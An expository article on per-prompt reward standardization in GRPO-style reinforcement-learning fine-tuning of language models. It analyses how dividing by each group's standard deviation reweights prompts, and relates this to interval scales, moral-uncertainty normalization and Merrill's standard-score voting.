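# Per-prompt reward standardization and the comparison of values across situations

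## How rewards are rescaled in fine-tuning

Per-prompt reward standardization is a step in training large language models by reinforcement learning, which improves a system by scoring what it does. A trainer samples several responses to one prompt, scores each of them, subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. The scores on every prompt then have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. As a result, a prompt whose responses differed widely in quality has the same spread of scores as a prompt whose responses were nearly equally good. Whether it is sound to treat the two prompts alike is partly an engineering question, but it is also a version of an older question in decision theory and welfare economics about how to put values from different situations, or from different people, on one scale.

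### From a prompt to a gradient step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Seen this way it is a *policy*, written π(y|x) for a prompt x and a response y. Its parameters θ, the billions of numbers inside the network, fix all of these probabilities at once. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets up the training problem for single exchanges in these terms: the prompt is the situation, the whole response is one action, and the episode ends there with a reward r(x, y). The aim is to raise the expected reward

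J(θ) = E[r(x, y)],

where the average runs over prompts from a training set and over responses from the policy.

Rewards come from two main kinds of grader. In mathematics and programming, software can compare the final answer with the known one or run a set of tests, and the reward is 1 or 0. Summaries and poems can't be checked this way, so developers ask people which of two responses they prefer and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model can score any response on a continuous scale.

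In each training step, the trainer draws a batch of prompts and samples G responses to each prompt, which form a *group*. A grader gives every response a reward. The trainer then converts each reward into an *advantage*, a number that determines whether training pushes the probability of that response up or down, and how strongly. The gradient ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that increases the log-probability of response y to prompt x fastest. The trainer multiplies each response's gradient by its advantage, averages the products over all responses in the batch, and moves the parameters slightly in the resulting direction. Every prompt in the batch contributes to this single update because all prompts share the same parameters.

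The simplest advantage is the reward itself, as in the classic REINFORCE rule. This gives the correct gradient on average, since ∇J = E[r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)], but it is noisy. If all responses to a prompt score between 5 and 6 points, the update pushes every sampled response upward, even the poor ones. It takes many samples for the better responses to gain probability and the worse ones to lose it. Trainers therefore subtract a *baseline*, usually an estimate of the policy's average reward on that prompt, so that the update immediately pushes worse-than-usual responses downward.

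### The GRPO advantage

For some years the standard method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which estimates the baseline with a *critic*, a further network that learns to predict reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek on a model for mathematics, dropped the critic and used the group's own average instead. They called the method Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. With rewards r₁, …, r_G for one prompt, mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of response i is

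Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ.

Every token of the response receives this same number.

For example, one prompt might ask for a drug dose and another for a short poem. A grader scores four responses to each on the same scale from 0 to 10. Two of the dosing answers are dangerous and two are sound, while the poems hardly differ in quality.

| Prompt | Rewards | Mean | Spread σ | After centring | After division by σ |
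|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | 1, 9, 1, 9 | 5 | 4 | −4, +4, −4, +4 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |
| Poem | 5.0, 5.2, 5.0, 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.1 | −0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |

After standardization, training pushes the policy away from the slightly flatter poem with the same advantage as from the dangerous dose. Small reward differences like the poem's are common because reward models often give similar responses close scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies even very small differences into values of order one.

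Shao and colleagues gave three reasons for using the group mean instead of a critic. A critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well when only the last token of a response carries a reward, because it has to produce an accurate value at every token. Finally, reward models are trained on comparisons between responses to the same question, which suits an advantage that makes the same kind of comparison. Shao and colleagues mentioned dividing by the standard deviation in one sentence, as part of normalizing the rewards, and gave no separate reason for it.

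Shao and colleagues' results do not give a reason to divide by the standard deviation either. Training on about 144,000 questions, with 64 responses to each, raised the model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. On a smaller model, GRPO beat a method that fine-tunes only on correct responses and weights them equally. Shao and colleagues credited this improvement to GRPO reinforcing or penalizing responses by different amounts depending on their reward, which subtracting the mean achieves without the division.

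The formula still spread. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents it as the template that practitioners already use with reward models. The paper's version adds a small constant to σ so that the fraction is defined even when all the rewards in a group are equal. Such a *silent group* gives no training signal with or without the constant, because its numerators are zero. The guide *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) still starts from the same formula and describes the later variants as GRPO with one or two terms changed.

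### Centring and the leave-one-out baseline

Subtracting the mean is easy to defend because a baseline b that does not depend on the response being evaluated changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not its average. The baseline adds the term −b · E[∇log π(y|x)] to the expected gradient. Since π · ∇log π = ∇π, the expectation in that term equals the sum of ∇π(y|x) over all responses, which is the gradient of the total probability. The total probability is always 1, so its gradient is zero and the added term vanishes.

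The group mean μ is not quite independent of response i, because it includes that response's reward rᵢ. The *leave-one-out* baseline bᵢ avoids this by averaging the rewards of only the other G − 1 responses, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) took this estimator from Kool and colleagues (2019) and applied it to learning from human preferences.

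The two baselines turn out to be nearly the same thing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the short proof. The sum of the group's rewards is rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, so μ = (rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ)/G, and therefore

rᵢ − μ = ((G − 1)/G) · (rᵢ − bᵢ).

For the first dosing answer the other three rewards are 9, 1 and 9, with an average of 6⅓. Its leave-one-out advantage is 1 − 6⅓ = −5⅓, and three quarters of that is −4, the centred value in the table. The factor (G − 1)/G is the same for every response and every prompt, provided all groups have the same size. Centring thus shortens the expected gradient slightly and leaves its direction unchanged, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. (The argument sets aside other parts of the GRPO objective: averaging over the tokens of a response, a cap on how far one update can move the policy,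 and a penalty for drifting from the starting model.)

This result averages over all groups, including silent ones. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) considers only groups that contain both right and wrong responses. In these groups, a correct response to a hard prompt receives too low an advantage on average, and a correct response to a sufficiently easy prompt receives too high an advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this bias. For example, if the policy solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a mixed group of eight still contains at least one success, so its mean is at least twelve times the true success rate. Under centring, this bias does limited damage to a single prompt's gradient, because silent groups contribute nothing to it and leaving them out makes the average gradient longer without changing its direction. But it lengthens some prompts'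 gradients more than others', so a trainer who replaces silent groups with fresh ones already weights prompts unequally.

### Why the division needs a reason

For a single prompt, dividing by σ is nearly as harmless as centring. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains models for multi-turn conversation, proves that for a fixed prompt GRPO's gradient approaches the ordinary policy gradient times 1/σ as the group size G grows, with an error proportional to 1/G. A trainer can cancel the factor 1/σ by multiplying the learning rate by σ.

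With two prompts, adjusting the learning rate can no longer cancel the division. The rate would have to be multiplied by 4 for the dosing prompt and by 0.1 for the poem, but the optimizer applies one rate to the whole batch. The division therefore changes how much each prompt counts in the shared step, by a factor that depends on that prompt's own spread. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, notes that reinforcement learning has long normalized advantages, but typically with one divisor for the whole batch, which leaves the prompts' relative weights unchanged.

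Murphy's reason for dividing prompt by prompt is that the normalization calibrates the rewards, so that a hard problem with a low average can still produce an update when one response does much better than the rest. Centring already does part of this. If one answer in eight is correct, its centred reward is 0.875 and each of the others has −0.125. Division changes these to about 2.6 and −0.38. Dividing is therefore justified only if such a problem deserves a larger update than centring gives it, relative to the other problems in the batch, which is a judgement about how to weigh one prompt against another.

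### Interval scales

Decision theory explains precisely what such a comparison lacks. A utility function represents a person's preferences, including preferences between gambles, as numbers. In the theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, consistent preferences determine these numbers only up to a choice of zero and unit. If u represents a person's preferences, so does a·u + b, for any positive a and any b. Numbers with this freedom form an *interval scale*, as everyday temperatures do. The step from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and this is still true in Fahrenheit. But it is not meaningful to say that 20 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees.

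A single utility function fixes the ratios between differences in utility, so we can say, for example, that the gap between two dosing answers is ten times the gap between two others. With two people's utility functions, u₁ and u₂, weighing a gain in one against a loss in the other depends on the ratio of their units, which neither person's preferences determine. The comparison therefore requires a further assumption, such as that the two functions already share a unit, or that their units should be chosen to give them equal spread.

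Standardizing a group is a change of zero and unit in this sense, with a = 1/σ and b = −μ/σ. The gaps between rewards of 2, 4 and 8 stay in the ratio of one to two, so standardizing preserves everything an interval scale fixes within the prompt. The new zero does no harm, for the reason given in the discussion of baselines. With reward models it may not even discard anything, since the usual model predicts people's choices from the difference between two scores on the same prompt, and adding a constant to all the scores on that prompt would not change any prediction. The new unit does matter, because the training step adds together terms from different prompts.

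### Voters or occasions

How serious this is depends on how one interprets a set of prompts. The prompts can be thought of as voters choosing among possible settings of the model's parameters. A prompt's utility for a setting is the average reward the model would earn on that prompt under that setting, and the trainer must choose one setting for all the prompts. On this reading, the trainer faces the familiar problem of adding up different people's utilities, and a principle of *equal say*, that voters of equal weight should have equal influence on the outcome, has some appeal. Prompts have no interests of their own, so the analogy is most natural when they represent different people or different graders, as when a training set mixes an answer checker for mathematics with a reward model for poems.

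The prompts can also be treated as occasions on which a single evaluator passes judgement. The objective Murphy gives has this form, since it averages one reward function, which takes the prompt as an input, over the training set. On this view, the eight-point gap between the dosing answers and the 0.2-point gap between the poems are on the same scale and can be compared. They measure the *stakes*, or how much it matters which response the model gives. Rescaling the rewards for each prompt to the same spread would override the evaluator's judgement of those stakes.

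The two readings can lead to opposite decisions about the same change to a model. Suppose a small parameter adjustment would raise the expected reward on the dosing prompt by 0.5 points and lower it on the poem by 0.05. A single evaluator would accept the adjustment because the net gain is 0.45. If the prompts are voters, and each voter's gains and losses are measured in units of its own spread, the dosing prompt gains an eighth of a unit and the poem loses half a unit, so the adjustment is rejected.

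Writing the objective with one function r(x, y) does not settle which reading is correct, because the same notation fits a collection of unrelated graders if the prompt determines which one scores the response. The correct reading depends on whether the rewards for different prompts share a common standard. The argument that prompts deserve equal say requires treating them as voters, since an occasion has no claim to influence. Anyone who objects that standardization removes differences in stakes between prompts has to show that the rewards had a shared unit before they were standardized.

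## The weights that standardization puts on prompts

In large groups, standardization divides each prompt's gradient by that prompt's own spread. If Jₓ is the policy's expected reward on prompt x and σₓ the spread of rewards there, the update for a whole batch is

standardized update ≈ average over prompts x of (1/σₓ) · ∇Jₓ

The factor 1/σₓ is the prompt's *implied weight*. With centring alone, every prompt has a weight of 1. Under per-prompt standardization, the dosing prompt, with a spread of 4, has a weight of 0.25, and the poem, with a spread of 0.1, has a weight of 10, 40 times as much. A difference of 0.1 points of expected reward on the poem then counts as much as a difference of 4 points on the dosing prompt.

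Two things determine this weight, and they separate neatly when a prompt has only two reward levels. Suppose the levels differ by Δ and the policy reaches the higher one with probability p. The expected reward is the lower level plus Δp, so ∇Jₓ = Δ∇p, and the spread is Δ√(p(1−p)). Dividing one by the other cancels Δ:

(1/σₓ) · ∇Jₓ = ∇p / √(p(1−p))

The size of the gap no longer affects the update. The remaining factor depends only on how often the policy already gives the better response. In the running example, p is one half on both prompts, so the ratio of 40 comes entirely from the gaps, which are 8 points and 0.2 points. With an answer checker, all the gaps are equal, so the weights differ between prompts only because of p.

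### Right-or-wrong rewards

If a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward on a prompt is the success rate p, and the implied weight is 1/√(p(1−p)). This weight is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p, so by the chain rule the standardized gradient on a prompt is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, whereas centring gives the gradient of p. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) independently derived this result in October 2025. In general, a method that multiplies ∇p by a function w(p) increases the average of F(p), where F′ = w.

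The observed success rate in a sample is noisiest when the true rate is near one half. Statisticians have long used the arcsine of the square root of the observed rate, because its noise is about the same at every true rate. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out this connection to statistics and leave open whether it makes training more stable.

The large-group weights are as follows, with division by the group's mean reward, another recent proposal, for comparison.

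| Success rate p | Centring | Dividing by σ: 1/√(p(1−p)) | Dividing by the mean: 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 1.0 |

Standardization gives equal extra weight to hard and easy prompts. Raising the success rate from 98.5% to 99.5% counts about as much as raising it from 0.5% to 1.5%, and about five times as much as raising it from 49.5% to 50.5%.

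Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain success rate. All of them increase with p, so a model flexible enough to solve every prompt with certainty would maximize them all. They compare this to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which usually lead to similar classifiers given enough data. But this argument assumes that a model can do well on every prompt at once. If improving on one prompt makes the model worse on another, or if training stops early, the weights affect which prompts the model solves better. Davis and Recht also say that the practical effect is hard to guess when there is more than one question.

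*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the same factor, division by σ, as a step size adapted to each prompt. Because prompts share parameters, a longer step for one prompt also gives it more weight against the others wherever their gradients conflict.

### Dividing by the mean

In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) replace the standard deviation in the denominator with the group's mean reward. In a large group the mean is p, so the weight is 1/p, and training increases the average of log p. They argue that supervised learning already does this, since a classifier trained on labelled images maximizes the log-probability of the correct label. In their view, people use reinforcement learning for reasoning problems only because they can't differentiate through sampling a response.

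Davis and Recht are more cautious. They find that fine-tuning on correct samples alone has nearly the same logarithmic objective, but they consider the logarithm a true likelihood only when a question has a single correct answer. A mathematics problem with one numerical solution meets this condition if all derivations that end in the right number count as the same answer, as they do in Tajwar and colleagues' setup. A programming task does not meet it, because many different programs pass the tests.

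The logarithm can also be written as a series:

log p = −[(1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + …]

The term (1−p)ᵏ is the probability that k independent attempts all fail. Maximizing log p therefore maximizes the sum, over all k, of the chance of at least one success in k attempts, weighted by 1/k. Centring keeps only the first term. In the practical version of the method, a group of G responses contains enough information for the first G − 1 terms, which makes the prompt's weight (1 − (1−p)^(G−1))/p. With groups of eight, this weight is 6.8 at a success rate of 1%, far below the 100 in the table, and it cannot exceed 7.

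Division by the mean differs most clearly from standardization on easy prompts, where it leaves the weight near 1. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that the rise in GRPO's weight at high success rates helps to narrow the range of solutions a model produces. A trainer can remove that rise without changing the denominator by multiplying the standardized advantages by one minus the success rate. The weight then becomes √((1−p)/p), which falls steadily as prompts get easier. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that the developers of the model Kimi 1.5 achieved the same effect by sampling prompts in proportion to their failure rate.

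Dividing by the mean also requires a meaningful zero, which standardization does not need and an interval scale does not provide. If the checker awarded +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, the expected reward would be 2p − 1, which is zero at p = 0.5 and negative below it, but the standardized advantages would not change. This requirement is harmless for a checker where zero means failure, but not for a reward model whose zero is arbitrary.

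### Why evenly split prompts still get the longest updates

The implied weight is smallest at p = 0.5, but Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* that GRPO's gradient is largest there. This is because the weight multiplies ∇p, which is small on very hard and very easy prompts.

To see how small, let s₊ be the average of ∇log π over correct responses and s₋ the average over wrong ones. Then

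∇p = p(1−p) · (s₊ − s₋)

The vector s₊ − s₋ points from wrong responses towards right ones. If its length is similar across prompts, centring gives an update whose length is proportional to p(1−p), and multiplying by the weight 1/√(p(1−p)) changes this to √(p(1−p)). At success rates of 50% and 1%, the centred updates have lengths of 0.25 and 0.0099 in units of that vector, a ratio of about 25. The standardized updates have lengths of 0.5 and 0.0995, a ratio of about 5. Standardization therefore reduces the hard prompt's disadvantage but doesn't reverse it. Dividing by the mean reverses it, because the length becomes 1 − p. Tajwar and colleagues found the corresponding pattern when they measured gradients on a set of mathematics problems, with the largest gradients on prompts the model almost never solved.

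Bay and Yearick give an exact version for a single group of any size. If k of G responses are correct, each correct response has the advantage √((G−k)/k) and each wrong one −√(k/(G−k)). Averaging over the group gives

update = (√(k(G−k))/G) · (s₊ − s₋)

where the averages s₊ and s₋ now run over the sampled responses. The length factor is the group's own standard deviation. In a group of eight it is 0.5 when four responses are correct and 0.33 when only one is. Without the division it would be the square of these values, 0.25 and 0.11.

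When rewards can take more than two values, Kim and colleagues show that the positive advantages in a standardized group sum to at most G/2. A group reaches this maximum when half its rewards are above the mean and half below, all at the same distance from it. Both groups in the running example reach it, so the poem's update is as strong as the method allows, even though its rewards differ by only 0.2 points.

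### Silent groups and the size of the group

A group carries no signal when its responses are all correct or all wrong. This happens with probability p^G + (1−p)^G, where p is the chance that a response is correct and G is the group size. This probability is high for hard prompts. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a small model solved 0.08% of grade-school problems when the prompt contained no examples. With groups of eight, 99.4% would have carried no signal, and a run of 6,400 groups would have produced about 40 that did. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, enough for 80% of groups to carry a signal.

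Silent groups also limit how unequal the weights can become. The large-group formula gives a prompt with a 1% success rate a weight of 10, but in a group of eight responses the policy usually fails every time, so the prompt contributes nothing. When the policy succeeds, the group nearly always contains exactly one correct response, whose advantage is √(G−1), or 2.6 for eight responses. The expected weight approaches this value as p approaches zero. The fourth column below shows the average of Bay and Yearick's formula over every possible k.

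| Success rate p | Silent groups, G = 8 | Weight, large groups | Weight, G = 8 | Weight, G = 8, redrawing the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 10 | 2.6 | 34 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 4.6 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

With groups of eight, the hardest prompts have only about 1.4 times the weight of an evenly split prompt. The common complaint that GRPO overweights extreme prompts is therefore much weaker at this group size than the arcsine formula suggests. The effect is stronger in larger groups, and the weight's limit is 7.9 with 64 responses. The cancellation of Δ does not depend on group size.

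Bay and Yearick measured both effects on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with the results of 64 attempts at each by the model Llama-3.1-8B. They counted a problem as extreme if the model solved it less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. In the large-group limit, extreme problems would supply 13.9% of the total gradient under centring and 24.7% under standardization, while the share from problems with success rates between 40% and 60% would fall from 22.8% to 17.5%. The calculation assumes that s₊ − s₋ has the same length for every problem. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, extreme problems supplied 14.3% of the gradient under centring and 17.0% under standardization, which fits the flatter weights in the table.

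On the same problems, 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 would give no learning signal because every attempt would have the same result. No group size could remove all such groups, because the model failed 4.0% of the problems on all 64 attempts and solved 7.2% every time. *PATS* (2026) shows that a group is most likely to contain both successes and failures when the success rate is one half, but warns against concluding that every task should stay at that rate.

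DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards silent groups and draws more until the batch is full. The effect on the weights depends on where the replacements come from. If the trainer draws a new prompt each time, a hard prompt enters the batch less often but has a larger average update when it does. These effects cancel, so the relative weights stay the same and every update gets larger. If the trainer instead draws new groups for the same prompt until one is mixed, the expected update is divided by the probability of a mixed group. A prompt with a 1% success rate then has 18 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate, as the last column of the table shows. The unequal weighting described in the previous section, which comes from replacing silent groups, arises only in this second case.

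Filtering also requires more computation. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, DAPO sampled responses to three times as many prompts per step as GRPO. Their alternative, Pilot-Commit, draws a smaller first round of samples for each prompt and continues only with prompts whose success rate in that round is between 12.5% and 75%. A prompt outside that range has a weight of zero for as long as the trainer skips it, so choosing prompts also changes their weights, although Kim and colleagues describe the method as leaving the training objective unchanged.

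Partial credit is another way to get a signal from groups that would otherwise provide none. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, split hard problems into sub-questions and reward the model for each one it answers correctly in sequence. Rewards can then differ within a group even when no response reaches the final answer. Standardization removes the scale of those differences, so seven rewards of 0 and one of 0.05 produce the same advantages as seven rewards of 0 and one of 1.

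### Graded rewards have no fixed objective

Davis and Recht prove that standardization always has an objective for right-or-wrong rewards, whatever the group size and whatever the value of the small constant that implementations add to σ. A larger constant brings the objective closer to the plain success rate. The proof relies on the fact that p alone determines both the mean reward and the spread.

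Rewards on a continuous scale lack this property, because policies with the same mean reward can have different spreads. The following sequence of changes to a policy shows the consequence on one prompt, where responses can earn 0, 4, 6 or 10 points.

1. The policy gives only responses worth 4 or 6, and the mean rises from 4.9 to 5.1. The spread is about 1, so the rule credits this change with 0.2/1 = 0.2.
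2. The policy shifts to responses worth 0 or 10 while the mean stays at 5.1. The credit is zero.
3. The mean falls back from 5.1 to 4.9. The spread is now about 5, so the rule deducts only 0.2/5 = 0.04.
4. The policy returns to responses worth 4 or 6 with the mean at 4.9. The credit is again zero.

The policy is back where it started, but the credits add up to +0.16. If the standardized update were the gradient of a fixed objective, the sum would be zero, because an objective has only one value for each policy. So the update is not the gradient of any function of the policy.

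On a single prompt this does little harm. In a large group the update is still a positive multiple of the gradient of expected reward, so the mean reward keeps rising. With several prompts, the rate at which training trades one prompt's reward against another's keeps changing. If the dangerous answers to the dosing prompt fell from half of all responses to 1%, the spread would fall from 4 to 0.8 and the weight would rise from 0.25 to about 1.3, even though a dangerous dose would be as harmful as before.

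In small groups, standardization can change even the direction of the update on a single prompt. *GradAlign* (2026) demonstrates this with three equally likely responses and groups of two. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference between the rewards and keeps only its sign. Suppose the three rewards are 0, 1 and 10. Their mean is about 3.7, so centring alone lowers the probability of both the middle and the worst responses. Standardization, on average, raises the probability of the best response and lowers that of the worst by equal amounts. It leaves the middle one unchanged, because its reward is above one of the others and below the other.

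Standardization lacks an objective because it divides by the standard deviation, and a method can use graded rewards and still have one. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the log objective to graded rewards by treating every reward level as a threshold that a response either passes or fails. The extended objective is the average, across all thresholds, of the logarithm of the probability of passing, which gives more weight to levels that the policy rarely reaches. Unlike the mean, it distinguishes a policy with steady, mediocre rewards from one with the same average reward and an occasional excellent response.

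The method also keeps the reward's unit. For each threshold, it splits one unit of credit equally among the responses that exceed that threshold. In the running example, the centred credits are +2 and −2 for the dosing answers and +0.05 and −0.05 for the poems, a ratio of 40 between the prompts, the same as with centring alone. A trainer can therefore emphasize rare successes without losing the differences in stakes between prompts.

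### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Many trainers subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The standard measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. With centring alone, the policy that maximizes expected reward minus the penalty on a given prompt is

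π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

If the trainer divides rewards by σ and σ stays fixed, the exponent becomes r/(βσ). Dividing the reward by σ has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying the penalty by σ. A prompt with a small reward spread therefore gets a weak penalty, and training can move the policy far from the reference on that prompt to gain very little reward.

On both running prompts, the gap between the better and the worse response is two standard deviations, so at β = 1 standardization multiplies the odds of the better response by e², or 7.4. Centring alone multiplies them by e⁸, or 2,981, for the dosing prompt and by e^0.2, or 1.2, for the poem. On the scale of the original rewards, the policy should almost never give the dangerous dose and should shift only slightly toward the better poem. Standardization instead shifts it moderately toward the better response on both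 prompts.

The algorithm Shao and colleagues published differs from this calculation in two respects, as Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out. The spread changes as the policy learns. And although Shao and colleagues designed the penalty as an estimate of the KL divergence, its gradient is that of the reverse divergence, in which the policy and the reference trade places. The policy at which training comes to rest then satisfies, for large groups,

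π(y|x) · [1 − (r(x, y) − μ)/(βσ)] = π_ref(y|x)

where μ and σ are the mean and spread under the trained policy itself. The exponential is gone, but βσ still appears as the effective strength of the penalty. With only two possible answers, the solution depends on β, on the reference and on which answer is better, and the size of the gap drops out completely.

The odds of the better response at β = 1, starting from a reference that gives each response half the time, are as follows.

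| Rule | Dosing prompt | Poem |
|---|---|---|
| Centring, KL penalty | 2,981 | 1.2 |
| Standardization with σ fixed, KL penalty | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Centring, GRPO's own penalty | 16 | 1.2 |
| Standardization, GRPO's own penalty | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The exact odds depend on the penalty, but standardization treats the two prompts alike under either one. (The figures are for large groups. With groups of two, GRPO's own penalty gives odds of 2.4.)

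In practice β is usually much smaller than 1. Vojnovic and Yun cite 0.04 as the default in a widely used training library. At that value, standardization gives the better of two answers a probability of at least 99.8%, however small its advantage and however rarely the reference policy gave it. With centring and the same penalty, the better poem's probability would reach 91%. Some trainers, including Kim and colleagues, drop the penalty, and then only the length of training limits how far the policy moves.

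Replacing GRPO's penalty with the true KL divergence does not restore the exponential formula if σ still changes with the policy. As the better response becomes more common, σ shrinks, which weakens the effective penalty βσ and lets the policy move further. Vojnovic and Yun show that for small β this continues until the policy gives the better response every time. With an even reference, their equation implies that this happens for any β below about 1.5. The odds of 7.4 at β = 1 therefore apply only if the trainer fixes σ in advance. If the trainer recomputes σ at every step, the odds rise past 7.4 until the policy always chooses the slightly better poem.

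## Giving every prompt equal influence, by standard deviation or by range

Weighting the poem 40 times as heavily as the dosing prompt looks like a mistake because one grader scored both on the same scale, but some training sets combine unrelated graders. Suppose a program marks mathematics problems 0 or 1, while a reward model scores essays from 0 to 100. The policy solves each problem half the time, so the spread there is 0.5, and a typical essay prompt has a spread of 10. If the trainer only centres the rewards, the essay's advantages are 20 times as large as the mathematics problem's. If the reward model's developers had expressed the same scores as fractions between 0 and 1, the essay's spread would be 0.1, and the mathematics problem's advantages would be five times as large as the essay's.

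The essays and the mathematics are the same in both cases. A trainer who only centres the rewards still weights the prompts according to the units that two unconnected teams happened to choose. Standardization gives the same advantages in both cases, so no prompt can dominate a batch merely because its numbers are large. This is the best argument for standardization where no shared unit exists.

### Equal say

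Moral philosophers face the same problem in asking how a person should act when she is unsure which moral theory is correct. On one common proposal, she multiplies an option's value under each theory by the probability she gives that theory, adds the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. The values must share a unit to be added, but each theory, like a person's utility function, fixes its values only up to a choice of zero and unit.

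Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, show how much depends on the unit used to compare two theories. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. Suppose the two theories agree about how much is at stake in a world with one inhabitant. In a world of billions, the differences between options are then far larger on the total view than on the average view, so the total view settles almost every decision about population size, even for a person who thinks it much less likely to be true. If we assume instead that the theories agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view settles almost every such decision.

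Their answer is the principle of equal say. If a person finds two theories equally probable, the theories should have equal influence on her decisions, in a sense that still needs defining. This is meant to keep the comparison neutral, so that the choice of a unit does not decide in advance which theory prevails. The principle also guards against what they call fanatical theories. A person might give a probability of one in a million to the view that lying is wrong unless it saves 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If that view and utilitarianism put the same value on a life, the one-in-a-million view determines what she should do in nearly every case in which a lie would save someone.

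Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors distinguish three aims that rescaling might serve, and each implies a different claim about prompts. The first is to describe how values really compare. For the dosing prompt and the poem, this would mean that the gap between a dangerous dose and a sound one is no more serious than the gap between two nearly equal poems, which nobody believes. The second is to reduce real differences deliberately so that no one party dominates. Their example is a "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so strong that they would override everyone else's. The third is to reach a decision when there is no true comparison between the values. The mathematics checker and the essay model are such a case, and the argument for equal influence is strongest there.

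### A voting rule with the same formula

In 1988 Samuel Merrill proposed an election rule that uses the same formula as the GRPO advantage. In his description, quoted in Accurate Democracy's *Standard-Score Voting System*, voters rate each candidate from 0 to 100. The counters then subtract each voter's mean rating from her ratings, divide by her standard deviation, and add up the results for each candidate.

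Merrill wanted to reduce the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose four candidates are worth 100, 70, 50 and 0 to a voter. If the counters simply add up ratings, the voter's best ballot is 100, 100, 0, 0. By Merrill's measure, it has an expected value of 4,000 to her, against 3,533 for an honest ballot. Under standard scores, the honest ballot is better, at 97.1 against 80. These figures assume that all close races are equally likely, and they can be compared only within the same rule. Moderate ratings lower the standard deviation, so dividing by it enlarges the other scores on the ballot. If each ballot is treated as a vector, standardizing gives them all the same length, and a ballot of fixed length has the highest expected value for the voter when it points in the direction of her true utilities.

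Teams that build graders could exaggerate their scores to gain influence on the model. Under centring, a team that doubled all its scores would double its influence, but under standardization it would gain nothing. Prompts themselves cannot exaggerate, and neither can moral theories, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) remark in *Moral Uncertainty* when they set aside worries about tactical voting.

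### Distance from indifference

A uniform function, which rates all options equally, has no influence on a decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore propose to measure a theory's influence by the distance from its values to the nearest uniform function. With n options, the values are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, and the uniform functions form the diagonal line on which all coordinates are equal.

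The dosing rewards are the point (1, 9, 1, 9). The nearest point on the diagonal is (5, 5, 5, 5), because the shortest path to the line meets it at a right angle, which happens where every coordinate equals the mean. Centring gives the step from that point to the rewards, (−4, 4, −4, 4), whose length is √(16 + 16 + 16 + 16) = 8. For the poem the length is 0.2. Giving both prompts equal influence means rescaling the two steps to the same length, and dividing by the standard deviation does this.

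The paper equates this distance with the standard deviation, but the distance is √n times as large, where n is the number of options (here 8 = √4 · 4). The slip is harmless when n is fixed, because every distance then contains the same factor. It would matter if a trainer sampled 64 responses to some prompts and four to others. After standardization, all the groups would have the same standard deviation, but the larger ones would be at a distance of 8 from the diagonal and the smaller ones at a distance of 2.

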